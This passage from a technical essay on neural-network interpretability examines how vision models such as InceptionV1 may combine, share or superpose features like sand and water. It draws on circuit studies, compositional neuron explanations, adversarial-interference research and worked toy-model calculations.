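The dog-head circuit spans four layers and merges alternative views instead of parts. Over three of those layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At every step each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Finally, some neurons receive excitation from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way, which is the "unioning over cases" mentioned earlier.

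The spatial grids support this account. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it belongs. At the union step, the area of excitation extends from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads converge on the same point. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find this much structure, because the network could have got a similar result from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

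The mutual inhibition is what makes the circuit resemble an XOR. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let each pathway subtract k times the other's evidence:

left = ReLU(l − k·r), right = ReLU(r − k·l), joined = left + right

If only one head is present, the joined neuron gives 1 whatever the value of k. If both are present and k is at most 1, each pathway gives 1 − k, for a total of 2 − 2k.

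| Inhibition k | One head | Both heads | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Sum |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Union |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Exclusive OR |

The same wiring can thus produce a sum, a union or an exclusive OR, depending on the strength of the inhibition. Olah and colleagues claim only "some XOR like properties", and don't measure where the circuit lies on this scale. They also note that eyes, fur and other parts reach the later head detectors by more direct routes, which would make the result less clear. An image of two dogs nose to nose, with both heads in the same window, would be a good test.

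This example also shows how multiplying weights across layers can mislead. With k = 1, the evidence l reaches the joined neuron with a weight of +1 through the left pathway and −1 through the right, so the multiplied weight is zero. Someone who looked only at the multiplied weights would conclude that left-facing heads have no effect. Voss and colleagues describe a real case in mixed3b, where boundary detectors respond to a change from coarse to fine texture in either direction. The neurons two layers back that respond to fine texture excite or inhibit these detectors depending on the context, and these effects cancel in the multiplied weights.

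Tracing sand and water from mixed4c to mixed5b in this way would carry the same danger, because several layers lie between those two layers. Reading the weights one layer at a time could still help to distinguish the possible kinds of merger. If the sand and water pathways inhibited each other and then both excited the same neuron, that would suggest a union. A neuron excited by water at the top and sand at the bottom would look more like the car detector.

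Olah and colleagues planned to test their account of the dog circuit by editing its weights. This would be stronger evidence than reading the weights alone, because the account predicts specific results. For instance, removing the inhibition between the pathways should increase the response to two heads while leaving the response to one about the same.

### Seven kinds of evidence for a feature

Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for showing that a neuron detects what its label says, and apply them to the curve detectors. The sand-and-water case has two of the seven, both in a weaker form.

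| Evidence | Curve detectors | Sand and water |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised to excite the neurons show curves | In part: icons made from averaged activation vectors, not from a neuron |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that strongly excite a neuron contain curves in the expected orientation | None |
| Synthetic examples | The neurons respond to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | None |
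| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector stops firing and the next one starts | None |
| Implementation | The weights contain a readable method for detecting curves | None |
| Use | Later neurons for circles and spirals take the curve detectors as input | In part: attribution to "sandbar" |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand largely reproduce the neurons' behaviour | None |

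The handwritten circuit is the most demanding of these because it shows that the stated method is enough to produce the behaviour. A later article, *Curve Circuits*, calls the hand-built version an "artificial artificial neural network".

The seven kinds of evidence are not fully independent, because interpreting a neuron's implementation or use depends on labels that come from visualisations and photographs. Olah and colleagues also accept that all seven together cannot exclude a rare second cause of firing. They think the evidence does establish that curves make these neurons fire and that any other cause is rare or has a weaker effect.

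To identify a composite feature, one also has to know whether the neuron requires every part. Synthetic examples can test this because an experimenter can remove one part at a time. For a shoreline, one could paste sand and water textures into the same picture in every arrangement, then replace each texture in turn with neutral grey. One could also easily adapt joint tuning by sliding the waterline down the picture and recording which neurons in mixed5b switch on and off.

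The evidence for the car and dog-head neurons is also weaker than the evidence for the curve detectors. For the dog-head neuron, Olah and colleagues present a feature visualisation, photographs and the circuit, and suggest using a 3D model of a dog's head to generate synthetic examples. They acknowledge that some of the other methods take a lot of effort for such abstract features. Their evidence that similar features recur in other networks is anecdotal and covers only curves and one kind of texture boundary. Researchers have since begun to automate the search for circuits. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) do this for ResNet50, a convolutional classifier from 2015, in *Granular Concept Circuits*.

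### Neurons that look like amalgams

The idea that one neuron can cover several kinds of image is older than the circuits work. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called these kinds the neuron's facets. A "grocery store" neuron, for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Ordinary feature visualisation makes one image for the neuron, which tends to mix the facets.

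Their method separates the facets before it makes any images. For a hidden neuron, it takes the 1,000 validation photographs that activate it most and groups them into ten clusters by their activation vectors. It then averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and starts the optimisation from that blurred average instead of noise. For class neurons, it does the same with the training photographs of the class. This produces one image per facet, such as a red pepper, a green pepper and a pile of peppers for the "bell pepper" neuron.

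Nguyen and colleagues applied this method to a variant of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, two fully connected hidden layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the layer below, and a final layer with one neuron per class. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets became more varied. Many neurons in the fully connected hidden layers seemed to mix quite different things, and one seemed to combine a scuba diver with a turtle. In the final layer, each neuron's facets all seemed to belong to one concept.

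The 15 photographs that most strongly activated the diver-and-turtle neuron also included whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it might detect "something underwater". They offer two explanations, which could both be true. The method may have mixed divers and turtles in the same clusters, or the neuron may really be an amalgam that helps to recognise many classes. They tried two other techniques for tracing a neuron's response back to the image, but neither settled the question.

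Another of their experiments is weak evidence against the idea that averaging made the hybrid. They started the optimisation from blends of two photographs showing different facets of the same class, and the result usually showed just one of the facets. But they did this for class neurons, which were purer than those in the hidden layers, so the finding may not apply to hidden layers. It is also of little use for understanding atlas icons, because an atlas averages the optimisation target, not the starting image.

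A simpler possibility is that the neuron detects blue water. Divers, turtles, whales and sharks would then excite it because they share that background, and no concepts would have merged. Testing the neuron on images of a turtle on a beach and of empty open sea would help distinguish the two explanations.

This work is ten years old, and AlexNet was already dated when the work was published, but it is relevant to the layer where the sand-and-water icon appeared. That layer, mixed5b, is the last hidden layer of InceptionV1, and the mixed-looking neurons in AlexNet were also in its last hidden layers. If the same pattern holds for InceptionV1, an apparently fused activation in mixed5b is less surprising, and we can infer less from it about sand and water in particular. The parallel is loose because mixed5b is convolutional, and Nguyen and colleagues found that neurons in AlexNet's convolutional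 layers often represented a single, centred object.

### Does the network need the arrangement?

Even if a car neuron responds to windows above wheels, the classifier may not depend on it. Perhaps the network mostly adds up evidence from small patches, and their arrangement hardly matters. Brendel and Bethge (2019) made the best-known case for this view in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, by building a classifier that can only add up evidence from small patches.

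Brendel and Bethge's network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 convolutions replace many of the 3×3 ones, so that no neuron receives input from more than a small square of the image. It scores each square for every class and averages the scores, so moving the squares around would not change the result. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. On ImageNet, with squares 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel squares, it was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

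This shows that ImageNet is largely solvable without using the arrangement of parts, but not that ordinary networks solve it this way. Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested ordinary networks on photographs scrambled by a texture-synthesis algorithm, which roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, a 2014 classifier, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder.

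They also masked patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the losses in the class score. In a network that only adds up local evidence, the loss from masking everything equals the sum of the separate losses. The idea works well for a beach. Using the idealised sum, conjunction and union, with sand and water both at strength 1:

- For a sum, masking sand costs 1, masking water costs 1, and masking both costs 2.
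- For a conjunction, each of the three costs 1.
- For a union, masking either one costs nothing, and masking both costs 1.

VGG-16 behaved much like an additive network for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. Brendel and Bethge measured this with a correlation across images, which can miss an interaction that is consistent from image to image. If the loss from masking everything were always exactly half the sum of the separate losses, as it is for the conjunction above, the correlation would still be perfect. Comparing the losses themselves would be better for sand and water.

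In more recent experiments, older convolutional networks again made limited use of overall arrangement, but they did not rely on texture alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut 800 photographs into tiles and shuffled them. A ResNet50 with standard training kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3×3 grid of tiles, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid. It kept 80% when they smoothed away texture instead. Twenty human participants kept 76% on the 6×6 grid. A ResNet50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% on that grid, so much of the weakness comes from the training and not from convolution itself.

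In a picture 224 pixels wide, the coarse tiles are about 75 pixels across and the fine ones about 37. Shuffling the fine tiles ruined the standard ResNet50's performance, even though they are slightly larger than BagNet's squares. BagNet has to learn from small squares, whereas an ordinary network can learn larger structures, which shuffling breaks up. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet, which may account for part of the loss.

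In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Only the order of the pieces changes. A model scores a point only if it recognises both images, which would happen by chance in about 1% of pairs. ResNet-50, one of the 86 models tested, scored 16.67%. BagNets scored 5.5% at best, close to chance, which suggests that the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer.

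Some newer models did far better. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, recognised both objects in 77.78% of pairs, while a transformer of the same size trained on class labels managed 23.61%. The two had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues also compared the representations across layers. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model, images made of the same pieces were the most similar in the early layers, and images of the same animal were the most similar by the end. In ResNet-50, images made of the same pieces stayed the most similar through the last layer.

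The anagrams are artificial paintings, and a model might fail on them partly because of the style. Doshi and colleagues also say their test concerns whole objects and does not directly examine how parts combine, so a low score doesn't rule out a car neuron. The sizes are in fact quite compatible with one. A 5×5 grid of weights in mixed4c covers five positions in each direction, 16 pixels apart, or about 80 pixels. The car neuron's arrangement of windows and wheels is therefore about the size of the coarse tiles, and Burgert and colleagues left the structure inside those tiles intact. In mixed5b the same grid would cover about 160 pixels. If InceptionV1 resembles the standard ResNet50, it makes less use of arrangement at that scale, and a neuron in mixed5b that strictly required water above sand would be somewhat unexpected.

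Psychologists call a shape property configural if it depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on the parts themselves, a definition that *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) also uses. Whether a network learns such properties seems to depend heavily on its task. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, an Inception network and a ResNet trained to recognise faces both responded to changes in a face's layout and to changes in its features. Every face has two eyes above a nose, so a list of parts would be of little use for telling people apart. But few scenes in ImageNet other than beaches combine sand with water, so a list of materials may be enough to recognise a beach.

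The training images also matter. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) tested a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of images. When part of a cross was hidden, the network originally filled it in to match the symmetry of the whole figure. After further training on texforms, images that keep the texture and rough form of objects but are hard to recognise, it continued the nearest edges instead. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent transformers it tested can use shape cues to separate an object from its background, in several cases equally well with randomised textures. Both studies correct the general claim that deep networks ignore shape, but they tested newer kinds of network, so they provide little evidence about InceptionV1.

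The closest evidence for scenes in convolutional networks comes from *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* (Tang, Chin and colleagues, 2022). The researchers changed either the objects in a scene or their layout, and measured how much the activations changed in AlexNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet. All four networks were more sensitive to layout in early stages and to object identity in later ones. Sand and water are materials rather than objects, but if the same pattern holds for them, a late layer such as mixed5b would encode the presence of both more reliably than their layout. That would fit a sum, or two features active together, better than a shoreline detector built like the car neuron.

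## Unrelated concepts in one detector: cars and dogs, baseballs and sharks

The car neuron in mixed4c passes its signal to several neurons in the next block that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron there is devoted to cars. The two concepts share neurons but aren't fused into one, because a dog isn't a part of a car or another view of one, and the classifier still has to give them different labels. Someone who looked only at the later block could mistake this sharing for fusion.

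### A car feature on dog neurons

Olah and colleagues infer from this circuit that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Mixed4c has a neuron for cars alone, so the network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them in a later layer. If it could detect cars only through features that it also used for dogs, mixed neurons would be hard to avoid. They believe that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks. This is possible because a layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

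The circuit shows that the mixing was avoidable, but it doesn't quite show that the mixing is useful. Training might leave a car signal on dog neurons just because it does little harm there. Retraining the network with a wider block after mixed4c could test this, by checking whether a pure car neuron reappears.

Whatever the reason for it, the arrangement works only if cars and dogs seldom appear together. Suppose a layer has four neurons, one for each of four kinds of dog, A to D. A dog of kind A produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), and a car produces 0.5 on all four. The next layer can then read the two features as follows, where a to d are the four activations:

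dog A = ReLU(a − 0.5), car = ReLU((a + b + c + d)/2 − 0.5)

| At one position | Activations | Dog A reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dog A and car | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs A and B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one dog or one car, the car and dog readings are both correct. A dog in front of a car doubles both readings. Two kinds of dog at the same position are worse, because they give the same car reading as a real car. This example therefore works only if different kinds of dog also rarely appear at the same position.

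"Together" here means at the same position in the layer. A dog and a car at opposite ends of a photograph produce separate activation vectors in the middle of the network, so they don't interfere. The condition is harder to meet in deeper layers, because receptive fields grow and the network finally averages over all positions.

Sand and water often appear together, so if their representations overlapped as those of the car and the dogs do here, both readings would be too high for every shoreline, as in the third row of the table.

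### Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

Feature visualisations of unit 55 of mixed4e, the neuron for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. This suggests that the unit does not simply detect a shape that cats and cars share, such as two round things on either side of a nose or a grille, because a detector for that shape would not need whiskers.

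Of the three things the neuron detects, only the car fronts are unrelated to the others. Cat faces and cat legs belong to the same animal, and a neuron that responds to either could be a union over cases.

Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A positive weight from unit 55 to a later neuron could mean that the later neuron responds to cats, cars, or both. Determining which would require looking at the later neuron's other inputs. For example, neurons that fire only for cats might inhibit a car detector.

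### Baseballs in the sea

Carter and colleagues found another kind of sharing in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* while comparing pairs of similar classes. They sorted icons by how much more each supported one class than the other and looked for any that seemed out of place. Then they pasted a matching object into a photograph and checked whether the label changed.

When Carter and colleagues compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the "scuba diver" side included something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.

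In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", the odd icon was on the shark's side and seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink inside of a shark's mouth. In mixed5b, its highest attributions were for various kinds of ball, with "baseball" at the top. When Carter and colleagues added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label became "great white shark". A larger baseball changed the label to "baseball".

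Simple addition could produce this sequence. Suppose the whale photograph gives scores of 5 for "grey whale", 4 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball", and a ball of size p adds 2p to the shark's score and 6p to the baseball's. The shark overtakes the whale once p exceeds 0.5, and the baseball overtakes the shark once p exceeds 1. Between those sizes the label is "great white shark", even though no part of the calculation looks for a baseball and an ocean together. (The example ignores the part of the whale that the ball covers.)

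In the third comparison, "frying pan" against "wok", noodles appeared on the wok's side. A patch of noodles was less effective at lowering the score for "frying pan". Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

They then tried ten patches, including the ones above, on 1,000 training images each of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended label in about 2 in 5 images, and in about 1 in 2 when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it didn't work just by covering up the original object. These rates come from one network, and from pairs and objects that people had picked because they looked promising. Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison yields such a patch, and that patches optimised by computer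 to fool a classifier work far more reliably. Their own patches are interesting because people designed them by reading the atlas, and many of them worked.

Of these examples, the baseball and the locomotive are cases of similar appearance. Carter and colleagues call such detectors "multi-use" features, meaning that they respond to very different concepts that look alike. A detector for red marks on a pale, curved surface would fire for both a baseball and a shark's open mouth. It would be a coherent feature that is awkward to name, without any merging or packing of concepts. Unit 55 is different because its visualisations show distinct sets of details. One could test the shark detector with a cushion that has red stitching. If the detector responds to appearance, it should fire for the cushion too.

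Noodles and woks often appear in the same photograph, so the classifier can give the noodle detector a positive weight for "wok". The detector doesn't need to respond to woks themselves, which don't look like noodles. This is the closest parallel to sand and water, which also look different and often occur together. The classifier could likewise give a water feature a positive weight for "sandbar" while the sand and water features remain separate.

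### How often late neurons mix unrelated things

To learn how common such mixtures are, we need to examine many neurons, not just a few striking ones. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes in the Places365 photographs. They looked for a description of each neuron, built from concepts that people had labelled.

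An earlier method, Network Dissection, gave each neuron the single concept that matched it best. Mu and Andreas allowed logical formulas instead, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their procedure uses photographs in which people have labelled each pixel, drawing on 1,105 concepts that cover scenes, objects, parts and colours.

1. Enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the photograph, and mark the pixels where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% across the whole collection.
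2. For each concept, mark the pixels that carry its label.
3. Score each concept by its overlap with the neuron, and keep the ten best.
4. Extend each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and keep the ten best of the new formulas.
5. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length, which was ten concepts for the main analysis.

Keeping only a few candidates at each step is known as beam search. The overlap score is intersection over union, or IoU:

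IoU = (pixels where the neuron fires and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of these holds)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The average over all neurons was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For instance, Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", but a longer formula described it as a detector of sports fields in general, except football fields, and raised its score from 0.05 to 0.17. Formulas of more than ten concepts brought little further gain.

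These are low scores. If a neuron and its formula mark equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means that only about 18% of the pixels in each set are also in the other. The formulas describe a real tendency of the average neuron, but they leave out most of its behaviour.

Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons with their formulas, and judged by hand whether each combination made sense.

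| Judgement | Neurons | Share of 128 | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, with related labels | 50 | 39% | Towers, or bathrooms |
| Coherent, with unrelated labels | 28 | 22% | "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails |
| Specialised | 10 | 8% | Water that is not blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | At least some of the concepts are unrelated |

Related combinations were more than twice as common as unrelated ones, but unrelated ones were still fairly common. The result depends heavily on human judgement, as the vertical rails example shows. Nobody had labelled rails in the photographs, so the search returned a list of things that have them. Someone who read only the formula would probably count that neuron as polysemantic. Some of the 31% may be similar cases in which nobody spotted the common property. The opposite error is also possible, because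 a neuron that looks coherent in its top 0.5% of activations may respond more weakly to something else.

Mu and Andreas also pasted objects into photographs, much as Carter and colleagues had done. One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and adding an igloo to a picture of a corridor changed the label to "clean room". The same edit failed on the three other networks they tried, so they attributed the effect to a peculiarity of ResNet-18. Another neuron, which supports "swimming hole", responds more strongly to water that isn't blue. Turning the water blue changed the label to "grotto" in many of the networks, which suggests that those networks learned the same bias from the training photographs.

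*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, criticizes Mu and Andreas for not validating whether their explanations are grounded in what the model does. The pasted objects are a small check of this kind, but Mu and Andreas chose them by hand. They also warn against treating the formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

### Why this method could mislabel a beach neuron

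None of the three coherent groups consists of neurons that require two concepts at once. Late neurons may compute conjunctions more often than this suggests, because the scoring applies AND to each pixel separately, which makes some conjunctions almost impossible to find. A pixel can be labeled both "water" and "blue", but hardly ever both "water" and "sand", even in a photograph full of both.

Suppose we have three photographs of six pixels each. One is a shoreline with three pixels of water and three of sand, one is all water, and one is all sand. A neuron that requires both materials nearby fires on all six pixels of the shoreline and on none in the other two photographs.

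| Formula | Pixels it marks | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 9 | 3 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Sand | 9 | 3 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Water AND sand | 0 | 0 | 0/6 = 0 |
| Water OR sand | 18 | 6 | 6/18 = 0.33 |

The best formula for the first neuron is "water OR sand", even though it computes a conjunction. A neuron that computes the union would get the same formula with an IoU of 1. In principle the score distinguishes the two, but the first neuron's score of 0.33 would look excellent in a layer where the average is 0.099. A label for the whole scene, such as "beach", would solve the problem by matching the first neuron exactly. Spatial relations such as "above" and "below", which Mu and Andreas left for future work, would also help.

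### Later versions of the search

Later work has examined several weak points of the method. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas over several ranges of a neuron's activation, not only the strongest activations. It also speeds up the search with a shortcut and proves that this still finds the best formula the beam search can reach.

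A larger set of labels has 1,198 concepts, which three connectives can combine into about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. An ordinary beam search scores only about 54,000 of these for each neuron. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces an algorithm that searches the whole space. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest score any extension could reach, and discards the formula if this maximum is lower than a score another formula is guaranteed to reach. In this setting it takes about as long as the original beam search, roughly an hour and a half per neuron.

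Beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The optimal search raised the average overlap for the affected ResNet neurons only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077, but it can change a formula's meaning more. Beam search gave one neuron the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron excludes ball pits in dining rooms. The photographs contain no ball pits in dining rooms, so they can't be used to test that part of the formula. The optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but limits the exclusion to flowers, where it can be tested on the photographs.

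This matters for the "specialised" neurons of Mu and Andreas, whose formulas all contain AND NOT. It is also the sandbar problem, because we can't distinguish two accounts of a neuron using a collection that lacks the right counterexamples.

The choice of vocabulary seems to matter more than the search. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin replace human labels with a model that can mark any concept the user names. They compared the two kinds of label on a ResNet-18 scene classifier, after dividing each neuron's activations into five ranges. In the highest range, the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others arose because the right concept was missing from the list. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but both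 methods gave it a label like "trade name". Adding the missing concepts improved the overlap.

A more worrying example comes from a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart. La Rosa and Gilpin applied the human-labelled method to it using general photographs of scenes. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That is more than three times Mu and Andreas's average, yet the network's training photographs of birds contain no pool tables. La Rosa and Gilpin call such matches hallucinations of the network. A neuron for some kind of bird could seem to combine birds with furniture just because someone tested it on the wrong photographs.

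The 31% figure is therefore only a rough estimate for one layer of one network. Still, it shows that unrelated mixtures are common enough to be a serious alternative explanation whenever a late neuron responds to two things.

### Adversarial attacks and overlapping features

If features share neurons, changing one should disturb others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks can exploit this. These attacks change an input slightly so that a classifier labels it differently, although a person would still give it the original label.

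The researchers began with an artificial task in which every feature was known. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer of m neurons, where m is smaller than k, so the directions for the classes have to overlap. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recalculate the correct answer after every attack and count an error only when the network's answer was wrong for the altered input.

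In this network, the best small change for moving an input from class j to class t alters the evidence for each class c in proportion to

v_c · (w_t − w_j)

where v_c is the direction along which evidence for c enters the narrow layer, and w_t and w_j are the directions along which the network reads the scores for t and j. Suppose there are two neurons, with whale at (1, 0), shark at (0, 1) and baseball at (−0.6, 0.8), and that each class enters and leaves along the same direction. Moving from whale to shark means following (−1, 1). The whale evidence changes by −1, the shark evidence by +1 and the baseball evidence by +1.4. Baseball has nothing to do with either animal, yet it receives the largest change because of where its direction happens to lie.

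Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity between the predicted and found attacks was 0.97 with six classes in two neurons and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

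Later experiments used vision transformers trained on ordinary photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps between the class directions predicted. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, produced a similar effect without a narrow layer because it restricted the activations to varying in only a few dimensions.

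There are two reasons to be cautious about the correlations on photographs. First, every class score in these networks is a weighted sum over the same narrow layer, so an attack that pushes the layer towards "car" must also shift any class whose direction overlaps with that push. This alone produces some correlation. Second, related classes also overlap. Stevinson and colleagues report that "cat" lies closer to "dog", as expected if similar animals share visual features. Their measure of interference therefore mixes the packing of unrelated features, as in unit 55, with ordinary resemblance, as in the baseball detector.

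Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for such attacks, not that it is necessary. Their direct evidence comes mostly from the class scores, where the features have known names. InceptionV1's mixed5b layer has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 classes, so the number of classes alone doesn't force the class directions to overlap. But the network could still have many more features than classes, or use fewer dimensions than it has neurons.

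The artificial task may also help explain why some pasted objects fool several networks and others fool only one. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs co-occurred in a strong common pattern, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. The igloo's failure on other networks is therefore consistent with an accidental overlap specific to one network. A patch that transfers is harder to interpret, since co-occurrence in the photographs, similar appearance and a common arrangement of overlapping features could all explain it.

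In an intermediate condition, Stevinson and colleagues paired the inputs so that partners switched on together. Training placed the paired features at right angles, which kept them from interfering. Sand and water resemble such a pair, so if InceptionV1 behaved the same way, it would keep them apart. But the artificial task requires the network to determine which member of a pair has more evidence. Tracking how much of the evidence was sand is less useful when the network only has to recognise a sandbar.

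## Toy models of two features that occur together

Whether a layer represents sand and water separately, overlaps them or stores only their sum may depend on how often they occur together in the training data and on the layer's capacity. This is difficult to test in InceptionV1 because nobody has a complete list of the features it represents. Toy models avoid this problem because researchers define the features themselves, and some of these models are small enough to work out by hand.

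### An autoencoder with known features

Elhage and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W compresses it to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the narrow layer. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. In the basic experiments, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

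Elhage and colleagues compared this network with one that has no ReLU at the end. The linear version can do no better than principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. When the features are independent, the linear version stores the m most important ones and drops the rest. The ReLU version did the same when most features were active at once. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than m of them along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

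### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the only features are sand, s, and water, w, and the narrow layer holds a single number. In the linear version, subtract each feature's average and scale both to have variance 1, and let r be their correlation, between 0 and 1. The layer stores h = αs + βw, with α² + β² = 1, and the variance of h is

Var(h) = α² + β² + 2αβr = 1 + 2αβr

The code's variance is largest when α and β are equal, so the best code is the sum of the two features divided by √2, which has variance 1 + r. The features have a total variance of 2, so the code retains a fraction (1 + r)/2 of it. This fraction is 90% at r = 0.8 and 50% at r = 0, where the layer could do equally well by storing one feature and ignoring the other.

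The model retains 90%, but the 10% it loses is the entire difference s − w, which distinguishes sand from water. If the two are equally common, the decoder's best estimate of each is (s + w)/2, so a sand dune and the open sea produce the same output.

If sand and water never occur together, the layer can instead store h = s − w and read it with two ReLUs:

sand = ReLU(h), water = ReLU(−h)

| At one position | Sum, s + w | Readings (sand, water) | Difference, s − w | Readings (sand, water) |
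|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sand alone | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Water alone | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The difference code represents inputs correctly unless both features are present. On a beach, sand and water cancel, so the position looks the same as one with neither feature. The sum code represents the beach correctly but misrepresents any input that has only one of the two features.

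The difference code, s − w, depends on the ReLUs. Suppose sand and water each appear at 10% of positions and never together. Their correlation is only −0.11, because both are usually absent. A linear readout of s − w then retains about 56% of the variance, while the ReLU readouts recover all of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same code for independent features, each present with probability p. In that case, the ReLU readouts explain 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are.

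We can also work out how much co-occurrence it takes for the sum to become the better code. Let both features have frequency p, and let c be the share of sand positions that also contain water. The sum code makes a squared error of 0.5 whenever exactly one feature is present, which happens with probability 2p(1 − c). The difference code makes a squared error of 2 whenever both are present, which happens with probability pc. The average errors are therefore

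sum: p(1 − c), difference: 2pc

The sum and the difference do equally well when water is present at a third of the sand positions (c = 1/3). The sum is better above that fraction, and the difference is better below it. A layer with a second dimension could store both features exactly.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with one hidden dimension on two independent features, varying the sparsity of both and the importance of one. The networks either used that dimension for only one feature or stored the two features in opposite directions along it. The solution changed abruptly from one to the other as sparsity and importance varied.

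The narrow layer in these models can hold negative numbers, which a ReLU neuron in InceptionV1 cannot output. But a ReLU neuron with a bias of 1 can still store the difference between the two features as 1 + s − w, which is 1 when neither feature is present, 2 for sand alone and 0 for water alone. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the narrow layer and let it learn a bias, training made the biases positive, so the ReLU hardly mattered.

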